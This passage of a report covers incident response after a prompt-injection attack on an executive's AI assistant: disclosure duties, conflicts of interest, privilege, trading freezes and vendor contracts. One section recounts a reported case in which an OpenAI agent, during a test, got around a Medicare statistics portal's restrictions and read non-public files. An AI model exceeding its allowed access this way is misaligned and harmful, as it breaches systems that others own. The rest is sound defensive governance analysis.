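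The most damaging item the attacker obtained, the maximum price for the acquisition, isn't personal data. The GDPR notification therefore depends on what else the assistant opened, and might concern only some employees' names and salaries. The 8-K depends more on the leaked price, because a large bid might matter to investors when a few salaries probably wouldn't.

The 8-K could also reveal the bid to the market. The SEC dropped a proposal that would have required every filing to state whether data were compromised, and a company needn't give technical details that would hinder its response. The company might therefore describe the compromised data only as confidential information about corporate strategy. Its lawyers would have to decide whether the filing would mislead investors by leaving out something they need.

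### When the victim outranks the investigators

The conflicts of interest that complicate switching off the finance chief's assistant also affect disclosure. She is a victim and a witness, and may be the head of security's boss, and she would normally help decide whether an incident is material. She also has to certify the company's disclosure controls in its regular reports, including the process for deciding what to publish about her own assistant.

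She should therefore withdraw from the decision and from supervising the investigation. US rules on codes of ethics support this without requiring it. Item 406 of Regulation S-K requires a listed company to disclose whether it has a code for its senior finance officers that covers the ethical handling of conflicts of interest, and to explain why if it doesn't. She can still answer written questions about the deal, because she may know better than anyone what damage the leak could do. Someone outside her department should check her answers. Her deputy is a poor choice because he depends on her for promotion.

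The board's audit committee is the obvious body to take over. Under SEC Rule 10A-3, a listed company's audit committee must consist of independent directors, and it can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The committee has to meet quickly, because the SEC counts it as unreasonable delay if a company intentionally defers a board committee's meeting on materiality past the normal time needed to convene it. If the finance chief withdraws because of her conflict of interest and nobody is ready to decide in her place, the company may miss its deadline. The company should name her substitute and the person who can switch off her assistant before any attack.

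Outside lawyers can investigate without fear of the finance chief, but they represent the company. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that legal privilege can protect employees' conversations with their company's lawyers. That privilege belongs to the company, which can later give it up. The lawyers should tell the finance chief this before they interview her, and she may want her own lawyer.

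Hiring the investigators through a law firm doesn't guarantee confidentiality. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The company should keep its factual record separate from legal advice and write that record assuming an opponent may read it.

The company should limit who reviews her mailbox. The US Justice Department's manual recommends a "privilege team" of people outside the investigation when prosecutors search a lawyer's office. The company can adapt this by having separate lawyers remove privileged messages before the security analysts see the rest. Meanwhile, the analysts can start with times, senders and tool calls, which they can usually check without reading privileged conversations. They should also be able to read the supplier's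 message immediately, because it came from an outsider and is the main evidence.

Anyone who reads the acquisition files or learns of an undisclosed material incident gains information that could make trading illegal. The SEC considered banning insiders from trading between a materiality decision and disclosure. It decided against the ban because the law already prohibits trading on such information and the four-day deadline leaves little time to trade. The deadline is a weaker reason when a company investigates for weeks before deciding whether an incident is material. In 2018 guidance, the SEC advised companies to consider restricting trades while they investigate a significant incident.

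The Equifax breach shows why an early trading freeze is useful. In 2017, the company's finance chief and three other executives sold about $1.8 million in shares days after staff noticed suspicious activity on its network. A committee of independent directors found that none of the four had known of the breach, but a freeze would have spared them the inquiry. Another Equifax executive, Jun Ying, went to prison for selling shares after working out that the company had been breached. The finance chief in the invented case probably can't trade anyway because she knows about the acquisition. The freeze should also cover her aide, the investigators and anyone in the accounts team who knows what happened, and it should apply to shares in the target company too.

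### Eighty-four days in the Medicare portal case

Notification can be slow even when no executive is involved. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending for an internal OpenAI test got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. No report describes this as prompt injection, so the case is evidence only about notification delay.

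OpenAI found the breach on 11 August and notified the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from breach to notification. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it to the agency. On 1 September, before the agency was notified, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister without mentioning the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

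In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's email reached a mailbox for public tip-offs at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody noticed it until a routine check on Friday afternoon. Staff began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agency passed the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email.

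The email was fairly informative. OpenAI said its model had made the server run instructions sent through the public interface, and had then read parts of internal files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, and it offered supporting evidence. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the portal doesn't contain individuals' private data, which makes the assurance about patients more convincing than OpenAI's search alone would.

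OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The task was large, since its review covered billions of test and training runs, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later, as the GDPR allows. Services Australia then took about five days to confirm the flaw, partly because OpenAI had used the wrong mailbox.

The Australian government apparently didn't detect the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why. The finance chief's company could likewise depend on the assistant's vendor to tell it about an attack. If the vendor took 84 days to warn it, a company that kept conversation text for 30 days would already have deleted the evidence. A company that kept the text for 90 days would have six days left to copy it.

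### What the assistant's vendor must tell its customers

When a vendor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, the GDPR requires the vendor to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. The vendor must report even a breach it considers low-risk, because assessing the risk is the customer's job. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for this notice. The European Data Protection Board generally treats the customer as aware only once the vendor has told it, so a slow vendor delays both the start of the customer's 72-hour reporting period and the warning to people at risk. Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles patient data has at most 60 days to notify its customer.

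The SEC's rule doesn't require vendors to notify their customers. A customer must disclose a material incident even if it happened on a vendor's systems, but it can rely on the information available to it, and the SEC generally doesn't expect it to make inquiries beyond its regular channels of communication with the vendor. This is sensible when the vendor is small and has nothing to report, but it gives a customer with a weak contract little reason to press a vendor for details.

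These duties begin with an actual breach, so they may not apply when a researcher shows that an attack is possible and the vendor finds no victims. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes a little further for the software products it covers. Under its original timetable, from 11 September 2026 manufacturers must tell affected users about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. But many assistants run purely as online services and may fall outside the act, and the published demonstrations in this field have no known victims.

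A missing log entry isn't in itself a personal data breach, so breach notification rules probably didn't require Microsoft to tell customers about the omissions in Copilot's audit log. The GDPR entitles customers to information showing that a vendor has met its obligations, but they are unlikely to ask about a fault they don't know exists.

A contract can fill much of this gap. For an executive's assistant, the company should ask the vendor to:

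- report a suspected attack on the company's accounts within 24 hours, before the vendor has finished investigating
- notify named security and legal contacts by phone as well as email, including one who doesn't report to the executive
- disclose any fault that left records missing or wrong, with its dates and the activities it affected, even if customers have nothing to install
- preserve prompts, retrieved material and outgoing requests as soon as the company asks
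- state which records it searched, and for what period, whenever it reports no evidence of access

The 24-hour term would leave the company two days to investigate even if a regulator counted its 72 hours from the vendor's discovery. If a large vendor refuses to change its standard terms for one customer, the company has to decide whether an assistant whose maker might not report a broken log should have access to its finance chief's mailbox.
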